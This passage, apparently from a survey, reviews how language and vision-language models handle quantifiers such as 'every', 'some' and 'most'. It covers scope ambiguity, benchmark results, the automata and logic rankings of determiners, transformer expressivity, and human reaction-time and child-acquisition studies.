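On the surface reading, the sentence is true, because Ann and Ben, who are most of the children, each climbed most of the trees. On the inverse reading it is false, because only tree 2 was climbed by most of the children. A system that skipped the intermediate step and checked all nine child-tree pairs would find that the child climbed the tree in only four, and would answer "false". That answer is wrong for the surface reading and matches the inverse reading only by coincidence.

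Nesting also makes small errors more serious. If the system miscounts Ann's trees, it counts only one child out of three as having climbed most trees and gets the whole sentence wrong. Testers can distinguish this kind of error from a failure to combine the parts by first asking which children climbed most trees.

### Building a reading and preferring one

A model can fail on a sentence with two quantifiers because it cannot build one of the readings, or because it can build both but selects a different one than people do. Only the first failure is evidence that the model does not compose meaning. Someone who takes "every child climbed a tree" to be about one particular tree has combined the sets correctly, even if few other people would choose that reading.

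According to *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023), about half of 2,000 sentences from simple Wikipedia text contain a quantifier scope ambiguity. A test that accepts only one reading of each ambiguous sentence will count some preferences for the other reading as errors.

*Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) gives an example with a quantifier in the restrictor. A model was asked how many states "every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment" refers to, and it seems to have answered one. The paper argues that most speakers would think of several states, and that the background knowledge behind this choice is unavailable to such models. But the prompt tests only which reading the model prefers, so it cannot show that the model was unable to build the other one. A couple of prompts are also little evidence about what language models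 in general can do.

To measure whether a model can build a meaning for a sentence, testers can accept any legitimate reading. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) does this for models that translate English into first-order logic. A hand-written grammar produces the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. For "every student saw a teacher", either order of the quantifiers passes. The checker's verdicts are almost always right, and it abstains when it cannot complete the search. Language models repaired 4.8 per cent of faulty formulas at first, 22.8 per cent when they received feedback, and 62.6 per cent when they saw the closest legitimate reading. These figures cover all kinds of mistranslation, so they do not show how often relative scope was the problem.

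Testers can also start from a formula, which fixes the order of the quantifiers and so leaves no room for preference. In *FOL2NS* (2026), a model turned formulas into English sentences. Nearly all the sentences were fluent, but many reduced nested formulas to simpler statements, and fewer than half of the examples the researchers inspected fully preserved the logical structure.

### Inference with two quantifiers

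In *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences*, Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2018) also removed preference from the test by stipulating that the earlier quantifier always takes scope over the later one. They generated sentences such as "every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock", in which the subject and object could each have "every", "not every", "some" or "no". A theorem prover then determined whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither.

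They trained five kinds of network on 500,000 sentence pairs. The last column of the table covers pairs in which neither sentence determines whether the other is true, only because some of their nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs differ.

| Network | All test pairs | Pairs that depend on the content words |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 69.7% | 82.3% |
| LSTM, which reads word by word | 95.6% | 26.9% |
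| Tree network, which follows the grammar | 96.0% | 31.1% |
| LSTM with attention | 95.8% | 35.7% |
| Tree network with aligned words | 99.9% | 98.1% |

Overall scores were about 96 per cent, but three of the networks made a systematic error. They learned the determiners, their order and the effect of negation, but mostly lost track of which content words went with them. They tended to treat "every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" as entailing "every wild baker sells some rock". The entailment would hold if the adjectives and verbs matched, because dropping "madly" would then be valid. The networks had therefore learned much of how two quantifiers interact, but failed to build the right meaning because they did not keep track of the sets being related.

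The aligned network avoided the error because its designers built it to compare the two sentences word by word and pass the results up the grammatical tree. Geiger and colleagues concede that it is highly specialised, so its success is little evidence of whether a general network would find the same method. Doubling the size of the sentence representations did not improve the other networks. Earlier work had found that simple tree networks could learn inferences with one quantifier, but that work used only nine content words, while this test had 100 in each category, so nesting may not explain the whole difference.

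*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* reports that on MQNLI, a later version of the test, the only models in the original study to exceed 50 per cent were also specialised tree networks. BERT's much higher score was therefore a large advance for a general model.

### People and models in English and Chinese

Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, measured preferences between surface and inverse readings. They wrote 30 sentences like "every child climbed a tree" and 30 like "a child climbed every tree", and translated them into Chinese. Each sentence came with two stories, one favouring the surface reading and one the inverse reading. For "every child climbed a tree", three children climb three different trees in the first story and take turns on the only tree in the second.

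The seven models were two versions of BERT, three small GPT-2 models and two Llama models with seven billion parameters each. One GPT-2 model and one Llama model were trained on Chinese. For each story, the researchers calculated the model's surprisal at the test sentence, a measure of how improbable the sentence is under the model. They took the interpretation whose story gave the lower surprisal as the model's preferred one.

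The human ratings came from Fang's earlier experiment with native speakers of English and Chinese and learners of each language. People favoured the surface reading for both types of sentence, and found the inverse reading less acceptable in Chinese than in English. The preference in English is stronger for "a … every", perhaps because a listener who hears "a child" first already has one child in mind.

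For "every … a" in English, six of the seven models also significantly favoured the story that fits the surface reading. For "a … every", four significantly favoured the story that fits the inverse reading, and the other three showed no clear difference. So the study's general conclusion that most models share the human preference for surface readings holds only for "every … a" sentences.

Even the agreement on "every … a" is hard to interpret. The sentence is true in the one-tree story on both readings, so accepting it there does not require the inverse reading. The wording of the stories may also affect surprisal. In a sample item, the surface story includes the exact words "every child climbed a tree", and repetition makes a sentence easier to predict whatever it means. Unless both stories repeat the test sentence equally, surprisal partly measures the repetition.

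Fang and colleagues also report that inverse readings were less likely in Chinese than in English for the BERT models, as they were for people. This difference probably has little to do with relative scope, because BERT's surprisal was also higher for the Chinese sentences after the surface stories. For BERT-base and "every … a", average surprisal rose from 1.8 in English to 3.7 in Chinese with the inverse stories, and from 1.6 to 3.7 with the surface stories. A fairer comparison subtracts surprisal after the surface stories from surprisal after the inverse stories within each language. For "every … a", this difference was smaller in Chinese than in English for all seven models, the reverse of what the human ratings would lead us to expect.

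In an exploratory test, Fang and colleagues asked a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, for the probability that each sentence would come next. It favoured the surface story in 96.7 per cent of the Chinese cases and over 73 per cent of the English ones, closer to the human pattern. In *Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs*, Fang, Li and Cong (2026) also prompted models to take on the persona of a monolingual or bilingual speaker, and found that this influenced their behaviour, so it is risky to treat a score from a single prompt as a model's fixed interpretation.

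The human baseline is in dispute. Scontras, Tsai and colleagues, in *Chinese Scope*, compared native speakers of Chinese and English and concluded that Chinese does not allow the inverse reading of sentences with "one" or "a" before "every", contrary to an earlier experiment. He and Fang (2025), in *Scope Interpretation*, made the weaker claim that the reading was less accessible in Chinese than in English. In their experiment, models based on BERT resembled people in English but not in Chinese. A model that accepts the inverse reading in Chinese has built a meaning that the language does not have if the grammar excludes that reading, but differs from speakers only in preference if they merely disfavour it.

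### Scope ambiguity with images

A picture can show which reading a speaker intends, so the same sentence can have different correct answers depending on the picture. *LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, 2026) uses pictures this way for 700 sentences with other structural ambiguities, such as whether "flying" in "a horse and a bird flying" describes both animals. The model sees a picture and chooses the interpretation that fits it.

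Their scoring separates the two kinds of failure better than ordinary accuracy does. A model that always chose its preferred reading of a sentence with two readings would be right for half of the pictures but never for both pictures of the same sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly for 88.9 per cent of the pictures and got every picture right for 77.7 per cent of the sentences. For the small model Gemma3-4B, the figures were 51.0 and 9.1 per cent. Random guessing would get every picture right for about 23 per cent of the sentences, so Gemma3-4B seems often to have kept the same answer when the picture changed. A stronger model's errors could still come from misreading the pictures, since human checkers matched only 92.9 per cent of the pictures to the intended meaning.

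*TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark that combines text, images and audio, has seven categories, none of which concerns the order of two quantifiers. One category covers the scope of quantifiers, negation and modal words. Its example is "every student did not finish the exam", which can mean that none finished or that not all did. The model must say which reading the speaker intends, and "cannot tell" is one of the possible answers. When the model is given only the sentence, this tests whether it detects the ambiguity or defaults to one reading, not whether it can build both.

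The sentence "a child climbed every tree" would suit the picture method well. Both readings are true of a picture in which one child has climbed all the trees, but only the inverse reading is true of a picture with a different child in each tree. Asking a model whether the sentence could describe the second picture would test whether it can build the inverse reading, and asking which picture fits better would test its preference between the readings.

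## Quantifying over what is in an image

The simplest kind of quantifier test can also use a picture in place of the scene. A network receives a set of objects and a query of a noun and a property, such as (dog, black). It must complete "… dogs are black" with "no", "few", "some", "most" or "all". The noun is the restrictor and the property is the scope, so the right answer depends on what share of the dogs is black.

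Sorodoc, Lazaridou and colleagues (2016), in *Look, some green circles!*, began with an easier version of the task. Each image held up to 16 coloured circles, and the network had to choose whether "no", "some" or "all" of them had a given colour. Every object was a circle, so the restrictor never changed. Their best network was right 88.8 per cent of the time for colours seen in training and 54.9 per cent for new ones. Guessing would give about 33 per cent. They attributed the drop to recognising colours, not to quantifying.

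Four members of that team also helped run the 2017 experiments with photographs, collages and dots. Sorodoc and colleagues now varied the noun, placed other things around the dogs, and added "few" and "most". The journal version is Sorodoc, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), *Learning quantification from images*.

### Weighting by the noun, then by the property

One of their networks, the quantification memory network, follows the theory of determiners closely. It treats the query (dog, black) like this:

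1. It takes a vector for each object in the scene and a vector for each of the two words, and maps them all into one space so that it can compare objects with words.
2. It measures how similar each object is to "dog" and multiplies the object's vector by the result. Dogs keep large values, and other things shrink.
3. It adds up the weighted vectors. The sum represents how much "dogness" the scene contains.
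4. It compares the weighted vectors from step 2 with "black", weights them a second time and adds them up. This sum represents the "black-dogness".
5. It joins the two sums and computes a score for each of the five quantifiers.

The network thus uses summaries of A and A ∩ B, but never of B alone. By conservativity, this is enough for any determiner. The network should exclude black cats at step 2, before it uses colour.

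The last step does not require division. At least 70 per cent of the dogs are black if the number of black dogs minus 0.7 times the number of dogs is zero or more, and this difference can be calculated as a weighted sum of the two summaries.

In practice the weights are a matter of degree, so the cats are partly counted. Take five white dogs and nine black cats, and treat each vector as a single number. If each dog gets a weight of 0.9 and each cat 0.3, the first sum is 7.2 and the second is 2.7, all of it from cats. The second sum is 37.5 per cent of the first, which looks like "some", but the right answer is "no" because none of the dogs is black. The network combines noun and property in the right order but still gets the wrong answer, because it only partly distinguishes dogs from cats.

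Most of the rival networks merge the two words before they process the objects. The stacked attention network, for example, turns "black dog" into one vector and uses it twice to weight the objects. This is a reasonable way to find black dogs, but it gives the network no separate summary of the dogs to compare them with. The comparison matters because three black dogs are more than half of five dogs but less than a fifth of twenty. Sorodoc and colleagues therefore also built a hybrid that applies the same attention mechanism to the noun first and the property second.

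### Photographs and collages

They made two datasets. The first has 2,888 photographs, each with at least six labelled objects of the same kind, such as bananas. It covers 29 kinds of object and 44 properties. The second has collages of 16 objects cut out of separate photographs, covering 161 kinds and 24 properties. To keep the collages plausible, they favoured things that people often mention together, such as a dog and a sofa. The networks received the objects from both datasets already cut out, so the networks did not have to locate them.

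The researchers made the collages because the data from the photographs were unbalanced. Of the 58,673 queries from the photographs, 31,222 had the answer "no" and only 1,628 had the answer "all". The researchers could sample equal numbers of each quantifier, but particular pairs of words still appeared more often with some answers than with others. In the collages, each pair went with each quantifier about a fifth of the time on average.

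For each dataset they divided training from test items in four ways:

- **Familiar:** nouns, properties and scenes could all recur, but never the same query with the same scene.
- **New nouns:** the test used kinds of object that were absent from training.
- **New properties:** the test used properties that were absent from training.
- **New pairs:** the test combined familiar nouns and properties for the first time.

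The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven networks. Guessing would give 20.

| Scenes | Network | Familiar | New nouns | New properties | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Words only | 53.5 | 28.3 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
| | Attention, words merged | 46.5 | 25.9 | 20.6 | 35.4 |
| | Memory network, noun first | 42.7 | 29.6 | 23.7 | 33.1 |
| | Attention, noun first | 51.5 | 30.9 | 20.0 | 42.4 |
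| Collages | Words only | 31.4 | 23.9 | 21.8 | 22.3 |
| | Attention, words merged | 37.5 | 26.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| | Memory network, noun first | 34.1 | 23.2 | 22.0 | 28.3 |
| | Attention, noun first | 45.2 | 28.6 | 22.1 | 26.0 |

On familiar photographs, the words-only network did best on "all" (71 per cent) and "no" (64 per cent), where word associations help most. On familiar collages, it fell to 31.4 per cent while the noun-first attention network reached 45.2 per cent, so information about the objects themselves clearly helped there.

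The fairest test of the theory-inspired design compares the two attention networks, since they share most of their components. The one that takes the noun first scored five points higher on familiar photographs, seven higher on new pairs in photographs and nearly eight higher on familiar collages. This is decent evidence that the order of operations helps, but the order isn't enough on its own. The memory network follows the same order without the attention mechanism, and on photographs it had the lowest score of all seven networks for both familiar queries and new pairs.

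The result for new pairs bears most directly on composition, but the 42.4 per cent is less reliable than it looks. The test's 1,340 items covered only 118 different pairs, so an easy or hard pair could change the score. In the collages, no network reached 30 per cent on new pairs. The noun-first attention network scored 26.0 per cent, and a simple network that just strung the words and objects together scored 25.5.

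### How much of the failure is recognition

All the networks stayed close to chance on new properties. This is little evidence about whether they could combine a noun with a property, because a network that has never learned what "furry" looks like cannot work out how many dogs are furry, however well it relates the two sets. Sorodoc and colleagues suspect that the poor results were partly due to the object vectors, which came from a network trained to tell kinds of object apart and may have contained little information about properties.

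Small recognition errors also lower scores considerably on this task. A network might always find the dogs and compare the two sets perfectly, but misjudge the colour of one dog in ten. Given six black dogs, it would get all six colours right only 53 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 6), and would otherwise fail to answer "all". A score of about 50 per cent is therefore compatible with flawless composition, but is not evidence of it.

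The noun-first attention network's errors fit this account. When the right answer was "all", it chose "all" 238 times, "most" 108 times, "some" 34 times, "few" 11 times and "no" 6 times. Misjudging an object or two would produce this pattern. For the same scenes, the attention network that merged the words chose "most" 177 times and "all" 97 times. The 96 per cent that a one-layer network scored on plain dots also supports this account, although the dots did not test whether the network could pick out the restrictor.

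Sorodoc and colleagues checked whether their network was ignoring the noun. They reasoned that if it was, black things other than dogs should confuse it. Its accuracy on familiar collages stayed the same however many such things there were. But that accuracy combines all five answers, so opposite effects could cancel out. If the network ignored the noun, extra black cats would make "no" harder to get right when no dog is black, but "all" easier when every dog is. Separate figures for each quantifier would have been more informative.

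### Five labels with fixed boundaries

Each scene has only one right answer in this task, so the five quantifiers cannot overlap. Sorodoc and colleagues defined them by the share of the restrictor that lies in the scope: 0 per cent for "no", up to 17 for "few", more than 17 but less than 70 for "some", at least 70 but less than 100 for "most", and 100 for "all". They took the 17 and 70 per cent cut-offs from an earlier study in which people judged how common properties are. The table below compares these labels with the standard definitions for six dogs. Its last column omits "few", whose definition is in dispute.

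| Black dogs out of six | Label in the task | True on the standard definitions |
|:---:|---|---|
| 0 | no | "no" |
| 1 | few | "some" |
| 2 | some | "some" |
| 3 | some | "some" |
| 4 | some | "some", "most" |
| 5 | most | "some", "most" |
| 6 | all | "some", "most", "all" |

On the standard definitions, "all dogs are black" entails "some dogs are black" whenever there are dogs, but on the task's definitions the two sentences cannot both be true. "Some" and "most" also stop being upward monotone in the scope. If four of the six dogs are black, "some" becomes false when a fifth turns black, and "most" becomes false when the sixth does.

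"Some" is no longer intersective either, because it depends on how many dogs are not black. Two black dogs count as "some" of six dogs but "few" of sixteen. All five relations remain conservative and quantitative, but a network that learned them perfectly would have learned the wrong meanings for "some" and "most".

The labels can be defended if the task is to choose the word that best describes the scene, since the best description is usually unique. Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the usual account that "some" logically means "some and possibly all", but listeners often strengthen it to "some but not all". One explanation is that they expect a speaker who could truthfully say "all" to do so. Choosing the best description is a legitimate thing to study, but an answer marked wrong may then be a true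 sentence that a speaker would merely avoid. Of the 397 answers that the noun-first attention network gave for "all" scenes, 380 were "all", "most" or "some", each of which makes a true sentence.

The cut-offs at 17 and 70 per cent also introduce error, because they don't match any fixed boundary in English and people differ in where they stop using "few" and "many". The network was most accurate on "few" and "some" when the share was well away from a cut-off. Pezzelle, Sorodoc and Bernardi (2018), in *Comparatives, Quantifiers, Proportions*, investigated whether a single network could learn to compare sets, use vague quantifiers and estimate proportions together. This approach at least treats choosing a word and estimating a share as different skills.

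Giving credit for every true answer would not fix the format, because a network that always chose "some" would be right about every scene with a black dog. Testers who want to use the standard definitions have to ask about one sentence at a time and include false sentences.

### Captions that are true or false

Kuhnle and Copestake's ShapeWorld generates images of coloured shapes with captions. It first samples a small world, choosing the number of objects and the shape, colour and position of each, and draws it. It then builds the logical structure of a caption, evaluates that structure against the world, and uses a grammar of English to turn it into a sentence. The network has to decide whether the caption is true. The correct label follows from the caption's semantics, so no proportion of objects is a borderline case for a quantifier, and "some" is compatible with "all".

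The range of captions is also useful. One of their examples is "more than a third of the shapes are cyan squares", whose restrictor is every shape in the image. A tester could pair it with "more than a third of the squares are cyan", which has similar wording but only the squares as its restrictor. A network that always compares the number of cyan squares with the number of all shapes would judge the first caption correctly but often misjudge the second.

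Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018), in *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, trained three networks on 500,000 such items with "no", "all", halves, thirds and quarters, modified by phrases such as "at least" and "less than". The test scenes could contain numbers of objects, and combinations such as red squares, that did not appear in training.

| Network | Scenes like those in training | Test scenes |
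|---|---|---|
| Basic image and text network | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| The same with stacked attention | 84.8% | 80.8% |
| FiLM | 97.7% | 97.0% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent. In the 60 arrangements of dogs and cats considered earlier, swapping the sets or ignoring the noun gave the right answer for "most" about 65 per cent of the time, so a network could hardly reach 97 per cent with either shortcut unless the shortcut happened to work unusually often in the test scenes. Kuhnle and colleagues give one score for all the quantifier captions, so it is unclear how many of them would expose each shortcut.

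FiLM has no separate component for the restrictor. It encodes the whole caption as one vector and uses that vector to adjust how it processes the image. The memory network was designed to avoid this kind of early merging, so FiLM's success is evidence against the idea that a network needs the restrictor-first structure. That structure seems to have helped Sorodoc and colleagues because their training sets were small, at most 7,000 items, and their objects were hard to recognise. FiLM, a general design, learned the task without it from plain shapes and about 70 times as much data.

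Poor recognition can spoil the answers of a network that already knows how to combine sets, and FiLM's results show that it can also prevent a network from learning how. When Kuhnle and colleagues let the shapes overlap, FiLM still judged 99.7 per cent of captions such as "there is a red square" correctly. On captions with numbers, such as "at least two shapes are green", it stayed near chance, at 55.2 per cent. It could learn the number captions with overlapping shapes if it was first trained on the simpler captions.

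Learning quantifiers did not mean that FiLM could learn relations in general. Trained on captions like "a red cross is to the left of a yellow shape", it scored 51.0 per cent. It again needed to start with easier cases, this time scenes with only two objects, and then reached about 95 per cent.

### "All", "only" and the move from pictures to text

*TRAVLR* (Chow, Tan and Kan, 2021) makes it harder for a network to pass by swapping restrictor and scope. Its sentences use "all", "some" and "only" and their negations "not all", "none" and "not only", and each scene is a grid of coloured shapes that includes irrelevant objects. "Only" is "all" with the two sets exchanged, so a network that swapped them would confuse the two words.

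They also split the training and test scenes by number. For "not all the circles are red", for example, the two sets used different pairs of counts for the circles that are red and those that are not. These are the pairs (a, b) from the tree of numbers, so the networks had to apply each quantifier to parts of the triangle that were absent from training.

Chow and colleagues trained four vision-language models of the time on 8,000 examples. With images alone, the models' F1 scores (close to accuracy on balanced data) on unfamiliar number pairs were 66.2 for ALBEF, 86.6 for VisualBERT, 95.1 for UNITER and 96.7 for LXMERT. No score was more than three points lower than on familiar pairs, so the models had apparently not just memorised which numbers went with which answer.

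The test also included a written version of each scene, which listed every object and its position. Models trained on the written scenes scored between 92.9 and 100, but models trained on images and then tested on text did no better than chance. If a model had learned "all" as a relation between any two sets, we might expect it to apply that relation wherever it could identify the sets. The failure is therefore some evidence that these models learned something tied to images. It is not conclusive, because the image training did not teach them to read a list of coordinates, so they may have failed because they could not tell which objects the list described.

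### Models of 2025 and 2026

All the scores so far come from obsolete networks. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested "all" and "some" on ten more recent vision-language models, the largest with about eight billion parameters. For the visual part, they used an image generator to make 200 pairs of pictures, such as one with only blue cubes and one with some orange cubes added, and discarded 60 pairs after checking them by hand. The text part describes similar scenes in numbers, for example 20 blocks of which 12 are red and 8 are blue.

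The four- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL answered nearly every question correctly in both parts. Most of the other models did well on "some", but many of them did badly on "all" when every object had the property and the right answer was "yes", often scoring at or below chance.

Padmanabhan and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards "no", which is easy to miss in an average score because of the test's design. Every "some" question has the answer "yes", and three of the four kinds of "all" question have the answer "no". A system that answered "yes" to "some" and "no" to "all", without looking at the scene, would get five of the six kinds right, or 83 per cent. The scores on the remaining kind, "all" questions with the answer "yes", matter most, and Qwen3-VL passed on those too.

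Poor visual recognition cannot explain the other models' errors, because the bias was especially strong in the text part. A model told that there are 20 blocks and that 20 of them are red does not need to recognise anything. Either it failed to relate the two numbers as "all" requires, or it related them correctly and still answered "no".

The Qwen3-VL result shows that small models can now distinguish "all" from "some" almost perfectly, at least in scenes that contain nothing outside the restrictor. Montero and colleagues' study has the same limitation, since it tests the share of all objects in an image that are squares. Models that reason step by step estimated this share well, but their use of "most" peaked at 51 to 70 per cent, whereas people's peaked at 91 to 100 per cent.

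Newer models also rely on association, much as the words-only network did. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asked leading models of the time to count. The models were right 17.05 per cent of the time on average. Removing the background raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that recognising the subject had led the models to give a remembered number.

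*CounterCount* (2026) extends this method to more subjects and marks the relevant region of each image. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* that current models still struggle with pictures chosen to violate common sense. The same method would suit quantifiers, which these studies do not test. Asking "are most of the bananas yellow?" about a picture of six bananas, five of them blue, would show whether a model bases its answer on the picture or on the usual colour of bananas.

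*Hob-VL* (Wang, Anand and Narang, 2026), published in October 2026, comes closer to testing composition itself. In a scene with three dogs, A, B and C, "every dog is black" is true if A is black and B is black and C is black. "Some" replaces "and" with "or", and "most" needs a longer formula that covers each pair of dogs. *Hob-VL* gives models formulas of this general kind, each using "and", "or" and "not" to combine ten facts about an image. In eight configurations with step-by-step reasoning off or minimal, accuracy ranged from 48.5 to 50.6 per cent on questions with two equally common answers. A model with reasoning switched on did much better on formulas in symbols but improved little when the same formulas were in English.

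These formulas are far more complex than any ordinary quantified sentence. Some join 24 clauses of five conditions each, so a model that performs at chance on them could still judge "every dog is black" correctly. However, judging that sentence requires first finding the dogs, whereas Wang and colleagues identify each object in their yes-or-no questions by a letter.

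## Counting, proportion and the case of "most"

The formula for "most dogs are black" has to cover each pair of dogs when there are three dogs, and ten groups of three when there are five. The formula gets longer as the number of dogs grows, and no single formula of first-order logic is correct for every number of dogs.

### Why first-order logic cannot define "most"

Suppose someone proposes such a formula with quantifiers nested n deep, so that it can refer to at most n individuals at a time. Compare a domain of n black dogs and n white ones with a second domain that has one more black dog. If one person picks up to n dogs, one at a time and from either domain, another person can match each pick with a dog of the same colour from the other domain, because neither colour runs out. The formula therefore has the same truth value in both domains. But "most dogs are black" is false in the first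 domain and true in the second, so the formula does not mean "most".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding a symbol for "more than half of all things" would not help. If we add a huge number of white cats to both domains, the cats that nobody has picked are all alike, so a condition holds of all of them or none. That alone determines whether the condition holds of more than half of the domain, so the new symbol gives no information about the dogs.

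### Ranking determiners by the machine that checks them

This theorem concerns definitions, but a relation that is hard to define may still be easy to check. In 1986 Johan van Benthem proposed ranking determiners by the simplest machine that can check them. The machine receives the members of the restrictor one at a time as a string of letters, with b for a member that is also in the scope and a for one that is not, matching the a and b in the number pairs that describe determiners.

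A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. Each letter either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and the sentence is true if the automaton ends in an accepting state. For "every", two states are enough. The automaton starts in the accepting state and leaves it for good at the first a. For "at least three", it needs four states to record whether it has read zero, one, two, or three or more bs. For "an even number of", it switches between two states at each b, so it keeps returning to a state it has left.

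No finite automaton can check "most". Suppose an automaton reads an a for each member of the restrictor outside the scope and a b for each member inside it. Because it has a fixed number of states, it must be in the same state after i a's as after j a's, for some i smaller than j. If j b's follow, it gives the same answer in both cases. But "most" is true of i a's and j b's, and false of j a's and j b's.

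A pushdown automaton can check "most" because it also has a stack, a pile of letters that can grow without limit, with only the top letter accessible. If the top letter is of the other kind from the new one, the automaton removes it and discards the new letter. Otherwise, it adds the new letter to the pile. "Most" is true if bs remain at the end.

Here are both machines on the string baabb, for five dogs of which three are black:

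| Dog | Letter | State for "every" | Stack for "most" |
|---|:---:|---|---|
| (start) | | accepting | empty |
| 1, black | b | accepting | b |
| 4, not black | a | rejecting | empty |
| 5, not black | a | rejecting | a |
| 2, black | b | rejecting | empty |
| 3, black | b | rejecting | b |

"Every dog is black" comes out false and "most dogs are black" comes out true.

Logicians have proved that the levels of this ranking match levels of logical definability. Van Benthem and Icard list the results:

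| Machine | Examples | Matching logic |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton that never returns to a state it has left | "every", "some", "at least three" | First-order logic |
| Any finite automaton | also "an even number of" | First-order logic with divisibility |
| Pushdown automaton | also "most", "at least two thirds of the" | Arithmetic with addition |

According to the encyclopedia, if pushdown automata can check each of two determiners, a pushdown automaton can also check a sentence that nests them, such as "most children climbed most trees". But checking a branching sentence with "most" as both determiners is intractable, which means roughly that the work can grow much faster than the size of the scene.

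The ranking assumes that composition has already been done. The string represents only the dogs, and its letters already record which of them are black. The ranking therefore measures only the work that remains after the restrictor has been identified and each of its members compared with the scope.

The order of the levels also depends on which operation one treats as basic. Van Benthem and Icard study a logic that can compare the sizes of two sets directly. This logic can define "most", but not "an even number of" or "at least a third of the". By that standard, "most" is simpler than "an even number of", which a finite automaton can check.

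### What transformers can express

Transformers are closer to the logic of comparison than to the automata, because an attention head can average over all positions in its input at once. Suppose the input lists the 14 animals from the earlier test (three black dogs, two other dogs and nine cats), and the network gives each black dog the value 1, each other dog −1 and each cat 0. The average is 1/14. With these values, the average for any such list is above zero exactly when most dogs are black, whatever the order of the list, so the network needs no stack.

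"An even number of" is much harder to handle in this way. Changing the colour of any one dog changes the answer but shifts the average only slightly, and less so in longer lists. With "most", a single dog can change the answer only near a tie. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, cite many results showing that transformers learn majority efficiently but not evenness, and mention evenness's sensitivity to single changes as one proposed explanation. So "most" is easier than "an even number of" for transformers to learn, the reverse of the automata ranking.

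The main theorem of Sälzer and colleagues covers far more than "most". They prove that transformers can express any condition built with "and", "or" and "not" from inequalities between polynomials whose variables are the counts of different words. One such condition is the reading of "many dogs are black" that compares the proportion of dogs that are black with the proportion of animals that are black. After multiplying out the fractions, the condition is that the number of black dogs times the number of animals exceeds the number of dogs times the number of black animals. The researchers also trained transformers on conditions that involve powers of a count, and the transformers learned them.

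Other theorems set upper limits on what transformers can express. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers (2022)* shows how to translate a transformer whose numerical precision grows only slowly with input length into a formula of first-order logic with an added majority quantifier. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders (2023)* relates transformers to a logic with quantifiers that count positions exactly. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding (2025)*, ordinary first-order logic is enough for "hard" attention, which selects the positions with the highest score, but the "soft" attention of actual language models, which spreads its weight over all positions, also requires majority quantifiers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers (2026)* places these results in a wider theory that matches logics with classes of circuits.

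The 2022 paper also shows that its logic can express "at least half of the positions that meet one condition also meet another", which has a restrictor and a scope. The theorem that a symbol for "more than half of all things" cannot define "most" does not rule this out, because the positions in a text have an order, unlike the members of a bare set of dogs. The tenth position can stand for the number ten, so a formula can record one count and compare it with another.

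The same logic can express "an even number of", so the upper limit does not explain why transformers struggle with that quantifier. The theorems show that suitable weights for "most" exist, but training may find others, so a trained model is not guaranteed to compute it.

### Response times and brain activity

If people check sentences as the automata do, "most" should strain memory more than "every" or "at least three". Szymanik and Zajenkowski (2008), in *Comprehension of Simple Quantifiers*, found that the time people take to understand sentences reflects the difference between finite and pushdown automata. They also found that people were significantly faster when the objects in a scene were ordered in a way that reduced the demand on memory than when they were arranged randomly. Order could matter because, with an alternating string such as babab, the stack never holds more than one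 letter. Their *Quantifiers and Working Memory* supports the earlier results with a task modelled on tests of memory span.

In *The relative contributions of frontal and parietal cortex for generalized quantifier comprehension*, Olm, McMillan and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 17 young adults as they judged sentences such as "at least half of the birds are in the cage" about pictures.

| Type of determiner | Correct | Response time |
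|---|---|---|
| "Some", "not all" and similar | 97.2% | 1,293 ms |
| "At least three" and similar | 95.6% | 1,261 ms |
| "At least half", "more than half" and similar | 85.4% | 1,797 ms |

The first two rows did not differ significantly. The ranking predicts this because automata that never return to an earlier state can check both types. The proportional sentences also produced more activity than the other types in parts of the prefrontal cortex associated with working memory.

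The theorem about stacks cannot explain this result, however. No picture contained more than four of the relevant objects, and up to that limit there are only 15 possible pairs of numbers. A finite automaton with enough states could check "most" for all of them without returning to a state. Olm and colleagues instead suggest that people count the birds, work out half of that number, keep it in mind, count the birds in the cage and compare. This is a plausible account of "at least half", but the stack procedure does not calculate a half, and "most" does not require it either, because one can compare the number of birds in the cage with the number of other birds.

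Hackl compared "most" with "more than half" in an experiment where people pressed a button to see each part of a scene in turn. Talmina, Kochari and Szymanik report in *Quantifiers and verification strategies* that overall times and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two phrases. Evidence that people use different procedures for verifying them would therefore have to come from the time spent on individual screens.

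### Which determiners children master first

Katsos, Cummins and colleagues, in *Cross-linguistic patterns in the acquisition of quantifiers*, tested 768 five-year-olds across 31 languages. The children saw five objects and five boxes, heard a sentence such as "most of the apples are in the boxes", and said whether it was right. In all 31 languages, the children did better with the word for "some" than with the word for "most".

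The ranking predicts that result but not the rest of the pattern. "All", "some", "none" and "some … not" each need an automaton with two states, yet the children found "all" the easiest and "some … not" the hardest. They did better with "all" than with "some" in 26 languages, and better with "some" than with "some … not" in 28. Katsos and colleagues suggest that children find upward monotone determiners easier than downward ones, and statements about all or none of a set easier than statements about part of it.

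Counting is not a good explanation either. Before the main task, each child had to show that they understood the numbers from one to five. The researchers calculated that, across the true and false items, a child would need to check an average of 6.5 objects for "some … not" and 7 for "none". If checking were the main difficulty, "some … not" should have been slightly easier, but the children did better with "none" in 29 languages.

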